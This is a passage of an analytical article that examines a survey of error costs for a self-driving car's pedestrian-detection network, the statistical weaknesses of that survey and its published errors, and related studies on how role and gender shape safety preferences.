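Either way, the respondents clearly rejected equal costs, which is not surprising. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether developers can ignore the disagreements between groups. A developer who has dropped the equal-cost rule still has to choose between a cost of 40,000 and 447,000 for the most dangerous error in the table.

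### Did the test shuffle answers or people?

Chan and colleagues used a shuffling test to check whether chance could explain the differences. They first calculated a single figure, F, for how far apart the two real groups were:

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between the two groups}}{\text{variation within the groups}}$$

They then shuffled the group labels at random and recalculated F, a million times. If the groups didn't really differ, the real F should look like a typical shuffled one. Only 0.52% of the shuffles produced a larger F than the real one for role, and none did for gender. They report the gender result as p = 0.00%, which means less than one in a million, not zero.

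This procedure is sound if the shuffled items are independent, but the survey's answers were not, because each person gave about ten on average. Chan and colleagues almost certainly shuffled answers and not people. They describe assigning groups at random to "cost valuations", and their formulas number the answers within each group and have no term for the person who gave them.

If a woman habitually sets every slider high, all ten of her answers count towards the women's average in the real data. Shuffling individual answers scatters them over both groups, where their effects on the gap largely cancel out. The shuffled groups therefore differ less than two random groups of people would, which makes the real gap look rarer than it is. Shuffling whole people, each with all their answers, would have avoided this problem. It would also have matched the design of the role comparison, since the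 website assigned roles to people.

The more alike each person's answers were, the more the test overstates the evidence, but Chan and colleagues don't report how alike they were. If everyone had given the same answer every time, the 5,045 answers would count as only 520 independent answers. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between a person's answers, the standard correction for clustered data would count them as about 1,400. A correction of that size could easily raise the p-value for the role result above 5%, the usual limit for statistical significance. The p-value for the gender result is much further below that limit.

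The test also covers the whole matrix at once, so it can show that two groups differ but not where in the matrix. Chan and colleagues report no separate test for mistaking a person for road. The published averages allow a rough check, because an average close to the end of a scale limits how widely the ratings can be spread. Suppose the ratings were as spread out as the averages allow, and each group of roughly 260 people provided only as much information as 100 independent people. The standard error of each gap would then be about 0.29 slider positions. The gender gap of 1.05 would be 3.6 standard errors and the role gap of 0.77 would be 2.6.

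Even on these pessimistic assumptions, chance is unlikely to explain the gender gap. It is a more plausible explanation for the role gap, because that gap is the largest of 30 differences and a few of those would look impressive by luck. But the role gap also concerns the error that anyone would have picked in advance as the most likely to divide passengers from pedestrians. It is probably real too, though less certain than the 0.52% suggests.

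### Random roles

The website assigned roles at random, so the people in each role should have been alike on average in age, gender, driving experience and everything else. If the gap between roles isn't due to chance, the role itself caused it, and the same population would set a cost about six times higher for the same streets when told to imagine being outside the car rather than inside it.

Whoever words the survey question can therefore influence the error costs. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so neither role is their true standpoint. A company that surveyed its customers as future passengers would probably get a lower cost for failing to detect a person than a city that surveyed the same people as residents, even if each person had one vote and nobody changed their mind.

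The survey's design made any effect of the outside role hard to detect. Every respondent saw the same photographs, taken through a car's windscreen, and those in the outside role had only a line of text telling them to imagine being a pedestrian. Some probably forgot or ignored it, which would have made the two groups more alike. A more vivid presentation might therefore have produced a larger gap. But the instruction could also have suggested to respondents that they were expected to put pedestrians first.

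Dropout could have weakened the random assignment. Respondents could stop whenever they liked, and the passenger role produced 2,744 answers against 2,301 for the outside role. Chance could easily account for that difference. But if people in the outside role stopped sooner because their task was harder, the remaining answers may have come from an unusually patient group. Chan and colleagues don't report how many people were in each role or when they stopped.

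### Gender was not random

The survey can show that women and men answered differently, but not that gender was the reason, because gender can't be assigned at random. The women may also have differed from the men in field of study, age, whether they drove and how they usually travelled. Of the respondents who gave their field, 40% were in the humanities and 24% in technology. If the men were more often engineers, for example, they might have been more likely to trust the rest of the car to correct an error, which could explain part of the gap. Chan and colleagues asked about all these characteristics but don't report a comparison of women and men with similar backgrounds.

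They also suggest that women and men may have reacted differently to the survey itself, citing research in which women reported more anxiety about computers and less confidence in using them. People who are unsure of a technical scale might choose extreme answers that look safer, or might trust the car less. This explanation is speculative, but either reaction would produce a gender gap even if women and men cared equally about pedestrians.

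Different factual beliefs could do the same. The photographs didn't show how fast the car was going, so respondents had to guess its speed and whether it could still stop. Someone who imagined a car at 50 km/h would rate a missed pedestrian as more serious than someone who imagined it at walking pace, even if both placed the same value on the pedestrian's life.

Whatever the cause, a panel's mix of women and men would affect its average. An equal mix from this survey would set the cost of mistaking a person for road at about 133,000. A panel with four men to every woman would set it at about 65,000, and one with only men at 40,000. A company that collected error costs from its own engineers could therefore get lower numbers than the public would choose, without anyone intending to favour passengers. This holds only if engineers show the same gap as these respondents, which nobody has tested.

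The gender comparison also omits 78 of the 5,045 answers. Some came from three respondents who gave their gender as neither female nor male. Chan and colleagues considered three too few to analyse, so they excluded them from the comparison of groups but included them in the average for all respondents. The other omitted answers came from a few people who didn't state their gender.

### Who the 520 respondents were

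The respondents were volunteers from what Chan and colleagues describe as a restricted region. They wrote their comments in German, and the researchers worked mainly at the universities of Wuppertal and Bochum. Of the 509 respondents who gave their age, 93% were under 30 and only 15 were older than about 39, which suggests that many were students.

The sample therefore included almost no older people, although a pedestrian of 80 is far more likely to die in a collision than one of 30. Children, who also often walk, were probably missing too, apart from some teenagers in the youngest group. About 85% of participants had a driving licence, but only 38% travelled mostly by car, while 45% mostly used public transport, 9% usually walked and 5% cycled. These young volunteers may have been more interested in self-driving cars, and more confident about them, than the general population.

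Chan and colleagues also averaged over answers rather than over respondents, so someone who rated thirty photographs counted ten times as much as someone who rated three. This gave the most weight to the most patient respondents, who may not have been typical even of this sample.

The survey's six categories grouped a child, a wheelchair user and an adult on a bicycle together as "human" and left out animals. The survey therefore can't show whether women, or people in the outside role, would want extra protection for particular groups.

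### How well respondents understood the task

Chan and colleagues ended their survey by asking how complicated it was, on a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). The 412 people who answered gave an average rating of 3.04, just above "challenging". The other 108 didn't rate it. Some of them may have left early because they found the survey too difficult, so the true average could be higher.

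In their comments, several respondents said they struggled with the sliders and the scale. One found it hard to position one slider in relation to the others, and another would have preferred school grades or marks from 1 to 10. Others found the reference error hard to use, understandably, because few people have a clear sense of how bad it is to mistake a car for a bus. One respondent asked what information the car's software would get from recognising a moving object, which is hard to do without if you have to judge the consequences of an error.

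Two respondents said they understood the questions only after answering several of them, so their first ratings were partly practice, but these count the same as all the others in the averages. Chan and colleagues think some people were so occupied with the controls that they had little attention left for the consequences, and may have fallen back on simple rules of thumb. One such rule would be "anything involving a person is very serious." People following it would assign a high cost both to missing a person and to seeing one who isn't there, and ratings by women and from the outside role were in fact higher for both kinds of error.

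Such confusion would have added noise in both roles, so it can't easily explain the role gap. It is a bigger problem for the gender comparison, because one group may have found the task harder than the other, and for anyone who wants to use the numbers themselves. The survey's evidence that the right cost is 324,000 is weaker than its evidence that people in the outside role rate a missed person as more serious than people in the passenger role do.

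Chan and colleagues take no position on using these matrices in a car. Some of them worked for Volkswagen and its software company, Cariad, and they write that carmakers could use such a survey only if its questions were clear to respondents. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with a larger or more representative sample, and there is no public sign that a carmaker has adopted its error costs.

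## Does a higher stated cost for missing a person lead to fewer missed people?

A higher stated cost does not necessarily lead to fewer missed people. When Chan and colleagues used the survey's average costs in a segmentation network, it missed more people with costs from the outside role than with those from the passenger role, and more with women's costs than with men's. This happened even though missing a person was rated as more serious in the outside role and by women. With all four sets of costs, the network still missed fewer people than with the equal-cost rule.

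### Missed people under each set of costs

The test used the 500 validation images in Cityscapes and a version of DeepLabV3+ that Nvidia had trained. A person counted as detected if the network labelled more than half of their pixels as human. Chan and colleagues counted misses within 46.5 metres of the car, their figure for the braking distance at 50 km/h, and within 20.6 metres, their figure for 30 km/h.

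| Costs used | Stated cost of taking a person for road | Missed within 46.5 m | Missed within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger role | 55,000 | 534 | 77 |
| Men | 40,000 | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 447,000 | 599 | 81 |
| Outside role | 324,000 | 607 | 82 |
| Equal-cost rule | Same as any other error | 745 | 90 |

Within the longer distance, replacing the equal-cost rule with the passenger role's costs cut misses by 28%, and replacing it with the outside role's costs cut them by 19%. The choice between the two roles therefore matters less than the choice to abandon equal costs, but it still makes a difference of 73 missed people.

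Within the shorter distance, the two roles differ by only five missed people. Even if the two sets of costs disagreed on only those five people, a 5–0 split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16. The evidence for a reversal comes almost entirely from people further away, who take up fewer pixels.

The absolute numbers are weak evidence of how current cars perform. The network dates from 2018, and it may have been trained on the same photographs used to test it. According to *Improving Semantic Segmentation via Video Propagation and Label Relaxation* (2018), which describes the network, Nvidia's researchers trained the version for their final benchmark entry on a different split of the cities, which put the standard validation cities into the training set. Chan and colleagues don't say which version they used. If it was that one, it would miss more people on unfamiliar streets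 than it did in the test.

### Why the order reversed

A cost matrix has a column of costs for missing a person and a row of costs for false alarms, one for each thing the software might mistake for a person. Chan and colleagues point out that women and respondents in the outside role gave higher ratings to both kinds of error, and that the two sets of higher costs counteract each other. They call the result "somewhat surprising" and doubt that respondents foresaw it.

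The published averages make it possible to work out where this happens. This table gives the two-category threshold for reporting a person (the false-alarm cost divided by the sum of the two costs) against each of the other five categories:

| Alternative to "person" | Passenger role | Men | Women | Outside role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8.7% | 11.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Pavement or other ground | 27.5% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
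| Sign or light | 44.3% | 46.0% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Fixed structure | 25.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Vehicle or bicycle | 50.0% | 54.0% | 62.4% | 69.6% |

Under the equal-cost rule, every threshold for reporting a person is 50%. The thresholds for women and the outside role are much lower when the alternative is road or pavement. When the alternative is a vehicle or bicycle, their thresholds are above 50% and higher than those of the other two groups.

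Suppose a patch of the image has a 60% chance of being a person and a 40% chance of being a parked car. Under the passenger role's costs, reporting a person has an expected cost of about 610 and reporting a vehicle about 910, so the software reports a person. Under the outside role's costs, reporting a person has an expected cost of about 1,260 and reporting a vehicle about 830, so it reports a vehicle. The software also reports a person under men's costs and a vehicle under women's.

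Almost all of this difference between the roles comes from one false-alarm cost. The two roles rated mistaking a person for a vehicle about equally serious, but the outside role rated mistaking a vehicle for a person about twice as serious as the passenger role did. The higher rating may have been a reasonable answer to the survey question, which highlighted a vehicle and asked how bad it would be to overlook it. Someone imagining themselves in traffic might well worry about the people in other cars. But the decision rule counted this rating as a reason not to report a person.

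Confusion with vehicles is probably also common, because many people in these images are partly hidden, as were most of the people the network confused in the 2019 experiment by Chan and colleagues. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) added detailed annotations of people to Cityscapes and found that fewer than 30% of the pedestrians were fully visible. Cyclists are another likely source of confusion, because the survey's categories put the rider under "human" and the bicycle under "vehicle", so every cyclist includes a boundary between the two.

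### A third label can win

The software can choose from six labels, but the thresholds against road only show when "person" beats "road". Taken alone, they make it look as if the outside role's version should have missed far fewer people than it did.

Take a patch with a 60% chance of being a person and a 40% chance of being road. Under the outside role's costs, these are the expected costs of each label:

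| Label | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3,200 |
| Sign or light | 3,400 |
| Fixed structure | 4,200 |
| Person | 4,300 |
| Pavement or other ground | 7,900 |
| Road | 194,000 |

The software would report a vehicle even though the network gave that label zero probability. This is because these respondents considered mistaking either a person or a stretch of road for a vehicle a fairly minor error. If they had set the cost of mistaking a person for road ten times higher, the software would still have reported a vehicle, because "road" would have been an even worse choice.

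With all six labels available, if a patch could only be road or a person, the outside role's costs make the software label it a person only when the chance that it is one reaches 78%. The threshold is 64% for the passenger role, 65% for women and 70% for men. All four thresholds are above the equal-cost rule's 50%. The largest numbers in the survey, on which the groups disagreed most, therefore mainly stopped the software from choosing "road" and did little to get people detected as people.

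The survey costs probably beat the equal-cost rule because of the thresholds against fixed structures, which are between 26% and 30% and don't change when the other labels are included. This category contains buildings, walls, fences, poles and vegetation, which are often behind a pedestrian.

### How well the explanation fits

The two-category thresholds against vehicles are lowest for the passenger role, followed by men, women and the outside role, the same order as the missed-person counts. Four groups would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, so the match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Real patches also often have three or more plausible labels, and these calculations don't show how common each mixture of labels was.

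Chan and colleagues could test this explanation by reporting which labels the missed people received, or by rerunning the passenger role's matrix with only the false-alarm cost for vehicles changed to the outside role's value. If the explanation is right, most of the 73 additional misses should appear in the rerun.

Another sample of respondents might not produce the same reversal. It depends on a gap between the roles of about a third of a slider position, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. Chan and colleagues report no test of whether the missed-person counts would be similar with different respondents. The result is good evidence that a group's answers can rate missed people as more serious and still lead to more of them, but much weaker evidence that pedestrians' or women's answers would generally have this effect.

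### When a higher cost does reduce misses

If all other costs stay the same, raising the cost of missing a person cannot make the software miss more pixels of people. The expected cost of the label "person" includes only false-alarm costs, so it stays the same while the expected cost of one or more other labels rises. Any pixel already labelled "person" therefore keeps that label. But the change may not reduce misses if the software then picks another non-person label, as with the road in the example above.

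The surest way to reduce misses is to raise every cost for mistaking a person for something else. Chan and colleagues describe a simple version, in which the cost of an error depends only on what the object really is. The cost of missing a person is then the same whether the software reports road, a car or a wall, and raising it lowers the probability needed to choose "person" over any other class. Their altruistic matrix of 2019 wasn't quite so uniform, but with it the software found nearly every person pixel. It chose "person" over "vehicle" at a probability of about 1%, compared with 50% to 70% under the survey's costs.

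Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, tested such uniform costs on a more difficult collection of images, 20,000 of Volkswagen's own street scenes. These included motorways and country roads and contained about a hundred times as many pixels of drivable surface as of people. On 200 images held out from training, they compared the equal-cost rule with the maximum likelihood rule, which assigns higher costs to missing rarer categories. Maximum likelihood cut the number of undetected pedestrians by 61% and raised average recall for people from 48.1% to 73.1%.

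Maximum likelihood also lowered average precision from 61.1% to 37.4%. The images contained 368 separate areas showing people. The equal-cost rule marked 289 areas and maximum likelihood marked 857. Many of the additional areas must therefore have been false alarms or fragments.

### The price in false alarms

Compared with these rules, the survey's costs changed the output only slightly. Chan and colleagues could barely see the differences between the labelled images. The table below shows recall and precision for people, counted in pixels. The last two columns, calculated from the published totals, give the average change per image from the equal-cost rule. Each image has about two million pixels.

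| Costs used | Recall | Precision | Extra person pixels found | Extra false person pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost rule | 91.8% | 88.2% | – | – |
| Outside role | 93.7% | 86.2% | 500 | 760 |
| Women | 94.0% | 86.0% | 600 | 860 |
| Men | 94.2% | 85.6% | 690 | 1,030 |
| Passenger role | 94.6% | 85.0% | 790 | 1,250 |

Groups with higher recall had lower precision. With the outside role's costs, the network missed more people but produced fewer false alarms. Under all four sets of costs, it added about one and a half false pixels for each additional correct one. The altruistic matrix did far worse in 2019, adding about 27 false pixels for each additional correct one, though with a different version of the network.

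The journal article's assessment from the car industry's point of view describes the false positive rate as almost unchanged. This understates the change, because the number of false person pixels rose by 22% with the outside role's costs and by 36% with the passenger role's. But it's hard to tell how much needless braking this would cause. A thin border of extra pixels around a real pedestrian would do no harm, whereas the same number in the middle of an empty lane could stop the car.

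Some of the increase was probably harmless. Chan and colleagues saw slightly larger outlines around people, and in the Volkswagen images the two rules disagreed mostly at the edges of objects. However, the maximum likelihood rule also produced isolated false detections. For the survey's costs, Chan and colleagues report how many people were missed but not how many were detected where there were none.

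### Errors in the published tables

The journal's table of missed people contains a mistake that was already in the preprint. It lists the total number of people within 46.5 metres as 2,394, but 534 misses out of 2,394 is 22.3%, not the printed 13.5%. All five percentages in that row fit a total between 3,943 and 3,952. The most likely intended number may be 3,942, which has the same digits as 2,394 but fits only four of the five percentages.

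But that would be surprisingly many people for this zone, because Zhang and colleagues counted 3,938 people at any distance in the same 500 images. Nearly all of them would have to be within 46.5 metres of the car. Perhaps 2,394 is the correct total for the zone, and Chan and colleagues divided by the number of people in all the images. The true miss rates would then range from 22% for the passenger role to 31% for the equal-cost rule. Or the counts themselves may include people further away. The figures for 20.6 metres are consistent with their total of 817. None of these possibilities changes the order of the groups.

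The text and the tables also differ on which group did best overall. The measure is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between a category's predicted and real areas divided by their combined area, averaged over all categories. The text reports the best score among the survey groups, 82.3%, for the outside role, but the table reports it for the passenger role and lists 81.1% for the outside role. The preprint has the same contradiction.

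The same measure for people alone also doesn't match the printed precision and recall. Those imply a value between 81% and 82% for every set of costs, but the table lists 79.9% for the passenger role and 82.7% to 84.1% for the others. Chan and colleagues may have averaged it differently. Until they explain these figures, the overall scores are a poor basis for ranking the groups. The missed-person counts are safer, since pixel recall puts the groups in the same order.

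### What this means for pedestrians

To protect pedestrians, a city might ask residents to answer as pedestrians and then use their costs instead of the passengers'. On these images, that change would have made the network miss 73 more people. Giving pedestrians' judgement more weight therefore doesn't guarantee that harm to pedestrians will count for more. Their protection depends on the whole set of costs, including some that don't seem to be about them, such as the cost of mistaking a bus for a person.

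The residents could reply that the count misrepresents what they asked for. It treats a person labelled as a vehicle and a person labelled as road as equally missed, but the outside role rated the road error over 200 times as serious. If the network's probabilities are accurate, each group's matrix produces the lowest expected cost by that group's own ratings. The outside role's costs may have caused more misses in total but fewer of the kind those respondents feared most. Nobody can check this without knowing how the missed people were labelled.

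This defence holds only if mistaking a person for a vehicle is harmless. It wasn't in Tempe, because Uber's software at times predicted that the "vehicle" would continue along a neighbouring lane.

The effect on injuries could be much smaller than the counts suggest, or could even be the opposite. The test used single photographs from one camera. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in a second, so software that misses someone at 45 metres has many more images in which to find them, and tracking or lidar might detect them sooner. The camera's 60-degree view is about 46 metres wide at the far edge of the larger zone, so the zone includes people on the pavement who may never enter the road. Chan and colleagues didn't simulate braking, and they counted a person standing in front of the car the same as one walking away from it.

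## What do other studies find about role, gender and safety preferences?

Unlike the error-cost survey, most other studies are about whom a self-driving car should kill if it can't avoid killing someone. People who answer as impartial citizens mostly value pedestrians at least as highly as the people in the car, but as buyers or riders they want more protection for themselves. Women and men make similar choices in these dilemmas, but in a large British survey women considered driverless cars clearly riskier than men did.

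### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

The best-known study is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. They ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 US residents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the main scenario, a car can avoid killing pedestrians in its path only by swerving into an obstacle, which would kill its passenger. 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger when this would save ten pedestrians, but average approval was 23% when it would save only one.

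In one of the surveys, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to minimise deaths, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Another 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for its morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 when they considered buying it themselves.

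Participants didn't want the law to impose the sacrifice either. Average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even with ten lives at stake, and people said they would be less likely to buy a car under such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths could therefore increase deaths by delaying a safer technology.

So the same person can want a different car as a customer than as a citizen. But nobody in these surveys was spending money, and they were told outright that the car might kill them. A customer might react much less strongly to hearing that the car brakes at a 2% chance that a person is ahead, instead of 5%.

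Ten years later, people in a city with robotaxis also became less willing to ride in a self-driving car when they were told whom it would protect. For *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025) surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio. In San Francisco, 26% knew self-driving cars well and had ridden in one, compared with 6% in San Antonio. Respondents first said how likely they were to ride in a self-driving car, then answered again for each of four rules the car might follow in an unavoidable crash. If the car always put pedestrians first, the share who were "very unlikely" to ride rose from 8% to 23% in San Francisco and from 25% to 37% in San Antonio.

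In San Francisco, willingness to ride fell under all four rules, including one that put passengers first if the pedestrian had broken the law. Under that rule, 15% were very unlikely to ride. The fall therefore doesn't show that riders object to protecting pedestrians, and some of it probably came from making people think about fatal crashes at all. In San Antonio, only the rule that always favoured pedestrians produced a statistically significant fall in willingness. Nazari and Noruzoliaee also ran a computer simulation in which San Antonio's willingness rises under every rule, but this contradicts the answers people gave, which are the better guide.

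### Two Swedish experiments

People usually favor pedestrians more when the question isn't about buying a car. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors random crash dilemmas and asks whom the car should spare. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports that Awad and colleagues (2018) found a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers in all three of their large clusters of countries. The visitors had sought out the website, so they may not represent the public in any country.

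Two Swedish experiments used better samples. The first, *Are Some Lives More Valuable?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2003), analysed 1,382 replies to a questionnaire mailed to 2,500 randomly selected people aged 18 to 65. Respondents acted as planners and chose seven times between two road projects. Each project would save between one and ten people of a given age group, either car drivers or pedestrians. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight respondents gave to saving each kind of person.

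Respondents valued saving a driver 17% to 31% less than saving a pedestrian of the same age, depending on the group of respondents and the age. The journal version, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2008), also reports that pedestrians consistently counted for more. Age mattered more than the type of road user. For respondents with children, saving a pedestrian aged about 10 was worth 5.6 times as much as saving a driver aged about 70.

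The researchers suggest that respondents considered responsibility or vulnerability. If they considered responsibility, the result may not carry over to self-driving cars, because a robotaxi passenger doesn't control the car. The result should carry over if they considered vulnerability, since a pedestrian is just as exposed whoever is driving.

Habla and colleagues ran the second experiment in 2017 with 1,317 members of a Swedish survey panel, who made 12,815 decisions. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve into the other lane, killing everyone on a pedestrian crossing. Each respondent saw ten versions with one to five people in each group, and was told to judge as an impartial spectator. A third of the respondents saw adults crossing legally, another third saw adults crossing on a red light, and the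 rest saw ten-year-old children.

| Pedestrians | Choices that killed the passengers | Passengers worth one additional pedestrian | Passengers needed to outweigh a single pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | 1.05 | 4.4 |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Children crossing legally | 89% | 1.45 | 5.9 |

The last two columns look contradictory. In the first row, a pedestrian's life seems to be worth about one passenger's in one column and more than four in the other. The explanation is that the statistical model contains a fixed reluctance to swerve, which applies once, however many people are on the crossing. For N adults crossing legally, the average respondent finds the two outcomes equally bad when the number of passengers is

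$$P = 3.33 + 1.05N$$

The 3.33 is a fixed penalty for swerving, so one pedestrian balances 4.4 passengers, but two balance 5.4, not 8.8. Lives count equally "at the margin" in the sense that each additional pedestrian adds about one passenger.

This fixed amount also explains how both Swedish results can hold. In the first experiment, neither road project involved steering a car at anyone and the model had no fixed term, so any preference for pedestrians had to appear in the value of each life. In the second, pedestrians died only if the car swerved, so the fixed amount could include both a preference for pedestrians and a dislike of swerving. Habla and colleagues list several possible reasons for the fixed amount, which their scenario can't separate: respondents may favour pedestrians, may blame the passengers for bringing a car onto the road, or may not want the car to kill by changing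 course.

The estimate that each additional life counts equally is also less certain than the sample size suggests. When adults were crossing legally, 53% of respondents chose to kill the passengers in all ten choices and 8% always chose to kill the pedestrians. The estimate must therefore come mostly from the other 39%, whose answers changed with the numbers. For children, the threshold of 5.9 passengers is outside the range tested, because the survey never put more than five people in the car. The higher value of each additional child also depends on the model. It falls from 1.45 passengers to 1.06 in a simpler model that Habla and colleagues report as a check, although the number of passengers needed to outweigh the first child hardly changes.

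### What happens if the car goes straight on

The American and Swedish results differ sharply on whether a car should save one pedestrian if that means killing a passenger, perhaps because the scenarios differed in who would die if the car went straight. In the American scenario, going straight killed the pedestrian, and only 23% approved of swerving to kill the passenger instead. In the Swedish scenario, going straight killed the passengers, and most respondents kept the car on course. If people mainly dislike a car changing direction to kill someone, they will seem to favour passengers in the American scenario and pedestrians in the Swedish one.

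The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The two studies also differed in country, wording and the numbers of people at risk. Habla and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2019) in which changing the car's default path did not change people's decisions.

*Customer Preferences and Implicit Tradeoffs in Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms* (Pugnetti and Schläpfer, 2018) reports a Swiss survey that used the American team's pictures and accident description, but told respondents that they were the driver and that any passengers were their family. The researchers expected people to protect themselves, but when the choice was between the driver alone and one adult pedestrian, 46% chose to sacrifice themselves. When the driver had one child aboard and the pedestrians were an adult and a child, 48% sacrificed their own side, and with two children in each group,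 49% did.

The survey had only 107 respondents, so none of these figures differs reliably from half. Most respondents were aged 25 to 34 and had no children, so they had to imagine the family they were sacrificing. The results are consistent with the survey's main conclusion that respondents valued passengers and pedestrians about equally, but the sample is too small to detect a modest preference either way.

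Pugnetti and Schläpfer calculate that a pedestrian's life was worth 0.84 of the driver's by dividing the share of respondents who sacrificed themselves by the share who didn't. This is unsound because the ratio measures how many people favoured each side and not how strongly. If every respondent had valued the pedestrian's life at 99% of their own, all of them would have saved themselves, and the formula would have put the pedestrian's value at zero. The 16% discount therefore can't be compared with the 17% to 31% from the Swedish road projects.

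### Experiments that assign the standpoint at random

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (Zackova and Romportl, 2018), a Czech experiment, tested the effect of a respondent's standpoint by randomly giving 430 people one of two versions of the same dilemma. In one version, the respondent was a passenger in a self-driving car about to crash. In the other, the respondent was voting in a referendum on whether such cars should kill their passengers or the pedestrians. Comparing separate studies can't isolate the effect of standpoint, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

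They conclude that the voting version is less biased and recommend it for public consultations. The experiment can show that the wording changes the answers, but not which answers are biased. Someone who votes on a general rule may be fairer to pedestrians, or may not picture the crash. Nobody was asked to imagine being the pedestrian, so the experiment compares passengers with voters, not with people outside the car. The respondents were also young, with a median age of 25, and nearly half were graduates, about twice the national share.

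Habla and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues also found that people made different decisions when they imagined themselves as bystanders rather than as involved in the crash. In the error-cost survey, the randomly assigned role changed the cost of mistaking a person for road about sixfold. Standpoint thus mattered in three experiments with different questions, which makes it more likely that the role gap in the error-cost survey was real.

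How far people would go to protect others is much less certain. Nazari and Noruzoliaee summarise two studies with conflicting results. Participants in experiments by Bergmann and colleagues (2018) were willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. Radun and colleagues (2019) used a situation that drivers actually face, in which a lighter car is coming towards you and you can avoid a possibly fatal collision only by leaving the road, where your own car might roll over. Their participants were clearly reluctant to endanger themselves. People may find it easier to say they would die for strangers when the scenario is unlike any drive they have taken.

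### How risky driverless cars seem from inside and outside

Preferences about error costs also depend on what people believe a car will do. Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked UK residents in 2016 to rate the risk of an accident that would harm them, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The researchers recruited volunteers online, and about two thirds were men. The averages below come from 916 people and are corrected for this imbalance.

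| Respondent imagined being | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, human-driven car | 2.90 | 2.73 | 3.06 |
| Passenger, driverless car | 3.18 | 2.79 | 3.54 |
| Pedestrian near human-driven cars | 3.52 | 3.34 | 3.70 |
| Pedestrian near driverless cars | 3.20 | 2.77 | 3.61 |

On average, replacing the human driver made riding seem riskier and walking seem safer. Both changes are statistically significant but small, at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. With driverless cars, the ratings for riding and walking are almost the same, so respondents didn't think these cars would protect passengers better than pedestrians, or the reverse.

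Women and men also differed in ways the overall averages don't show. Men thought riding in a driverless car was hardly riskier than riding in an ordinary one, but that walking near driverless cars was much safer. Women thought riding was about half a point riskier and walking only very slightly safer. The familiar finding that driverless cars seem riskier to passengers and safer to pedestrians therefore combines an increase in perceived risk found mostly among women with a decrease found mostly among men. Hulse and colleagues don't test this pattern separately.

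People rating driverless cars in general may imagine cars that drive differently from humans. In *Autonomy bias*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) removed that possibility by using only cars with human drivers. They showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short videos of these cars meeting pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights, and told each viewer that four of the cars, chosen at random, were self-driving. The analysis covers the 1,091 viewers whom the researchers believed they had deceived.

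Viewers judged the same encounter to be slightly worse for the pedestrian when the car was labelled as self-driving. The researchers expressed this effect as passing time, the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. A self-driving car would need to leave about 0.4 seconds more than a human driver for viewers to think the pedestrian equally comfortable, and about 0.1 seconds more for them to think the pedestrian equally safe.

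This result can be reconciled with the British finding that driverless cars made walking seem safer if people expect driverless cars to drive better in general but trust a particular manoeuvre a little less when they think a computer is performing it. The two surveys also took place five years apart, on different continents.

Gill and colleagues found that people disagreed widely, although the average was small. By their estimate, 41% of people would want at least one more second from a self-driving car, and 34% favoured it by at least one second. They calculate that satisfying 85% of the population would take 3.7 more seconds. That figure is probably too high, because each person rated only eight videos and much of the estimated spread is measurement error. A rough correction using the published standard errors lowers it to a little over two seconds.

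### Women and men

The British survey shows the clearest gender gap. Women rated driverless cars as riskier than men did, by 0.75 points as passengers and 0.84 as pedestrians. Each gap is about half a standard deviation, so many women gave lower ratings than the average man. The gaps were less than half as large for human-driven cars.

These beliefs could help explain why women set higher costs in the error-cost survey. Testing this would require a survey that collects both risk ratings and error costs from the same people.

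Other studies of perceived risk don't all find the same gender gap. Gill and colleagues cite Deb and colleagues (2017), who found women less willing than men to cross in front of self-driving cars. They also cite Nair and Bhat (2021), who found that gender had no direct effect on how safe people felt sharing the road with these cars. Nair and Bhat did find that women were more anxious about the technology, which made it seem less safe to them.

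The video experiment found a gender gap in the other direction. Men were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, but the "self-driving" label lowered their ratings of the encounters more than it lowered other viewers'. Gill and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that men trusted the technology more and so judged it more harshly when a car seemed to behave badly. A general question about driverless cars and a video of one near a pedestrian can therefore produce opposite gender gaps.

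Gender matters little in the dilemmas about deaths. Habla and colleagues compared the odds that men and women would choose to save the larger group and found an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no difference, with a margin of error from about 0.90 to 1.20. They report that gender differences in the Moral Machine data were significant but not sizeable. In classic dilemmas without cars, two studies they cite, by Fumagalli and colleagues (2010) and Friesdorf and colleagues (2015), found men more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several. A third, by Baez and colleagues (2017), found the same tendency, but the difference was very small.

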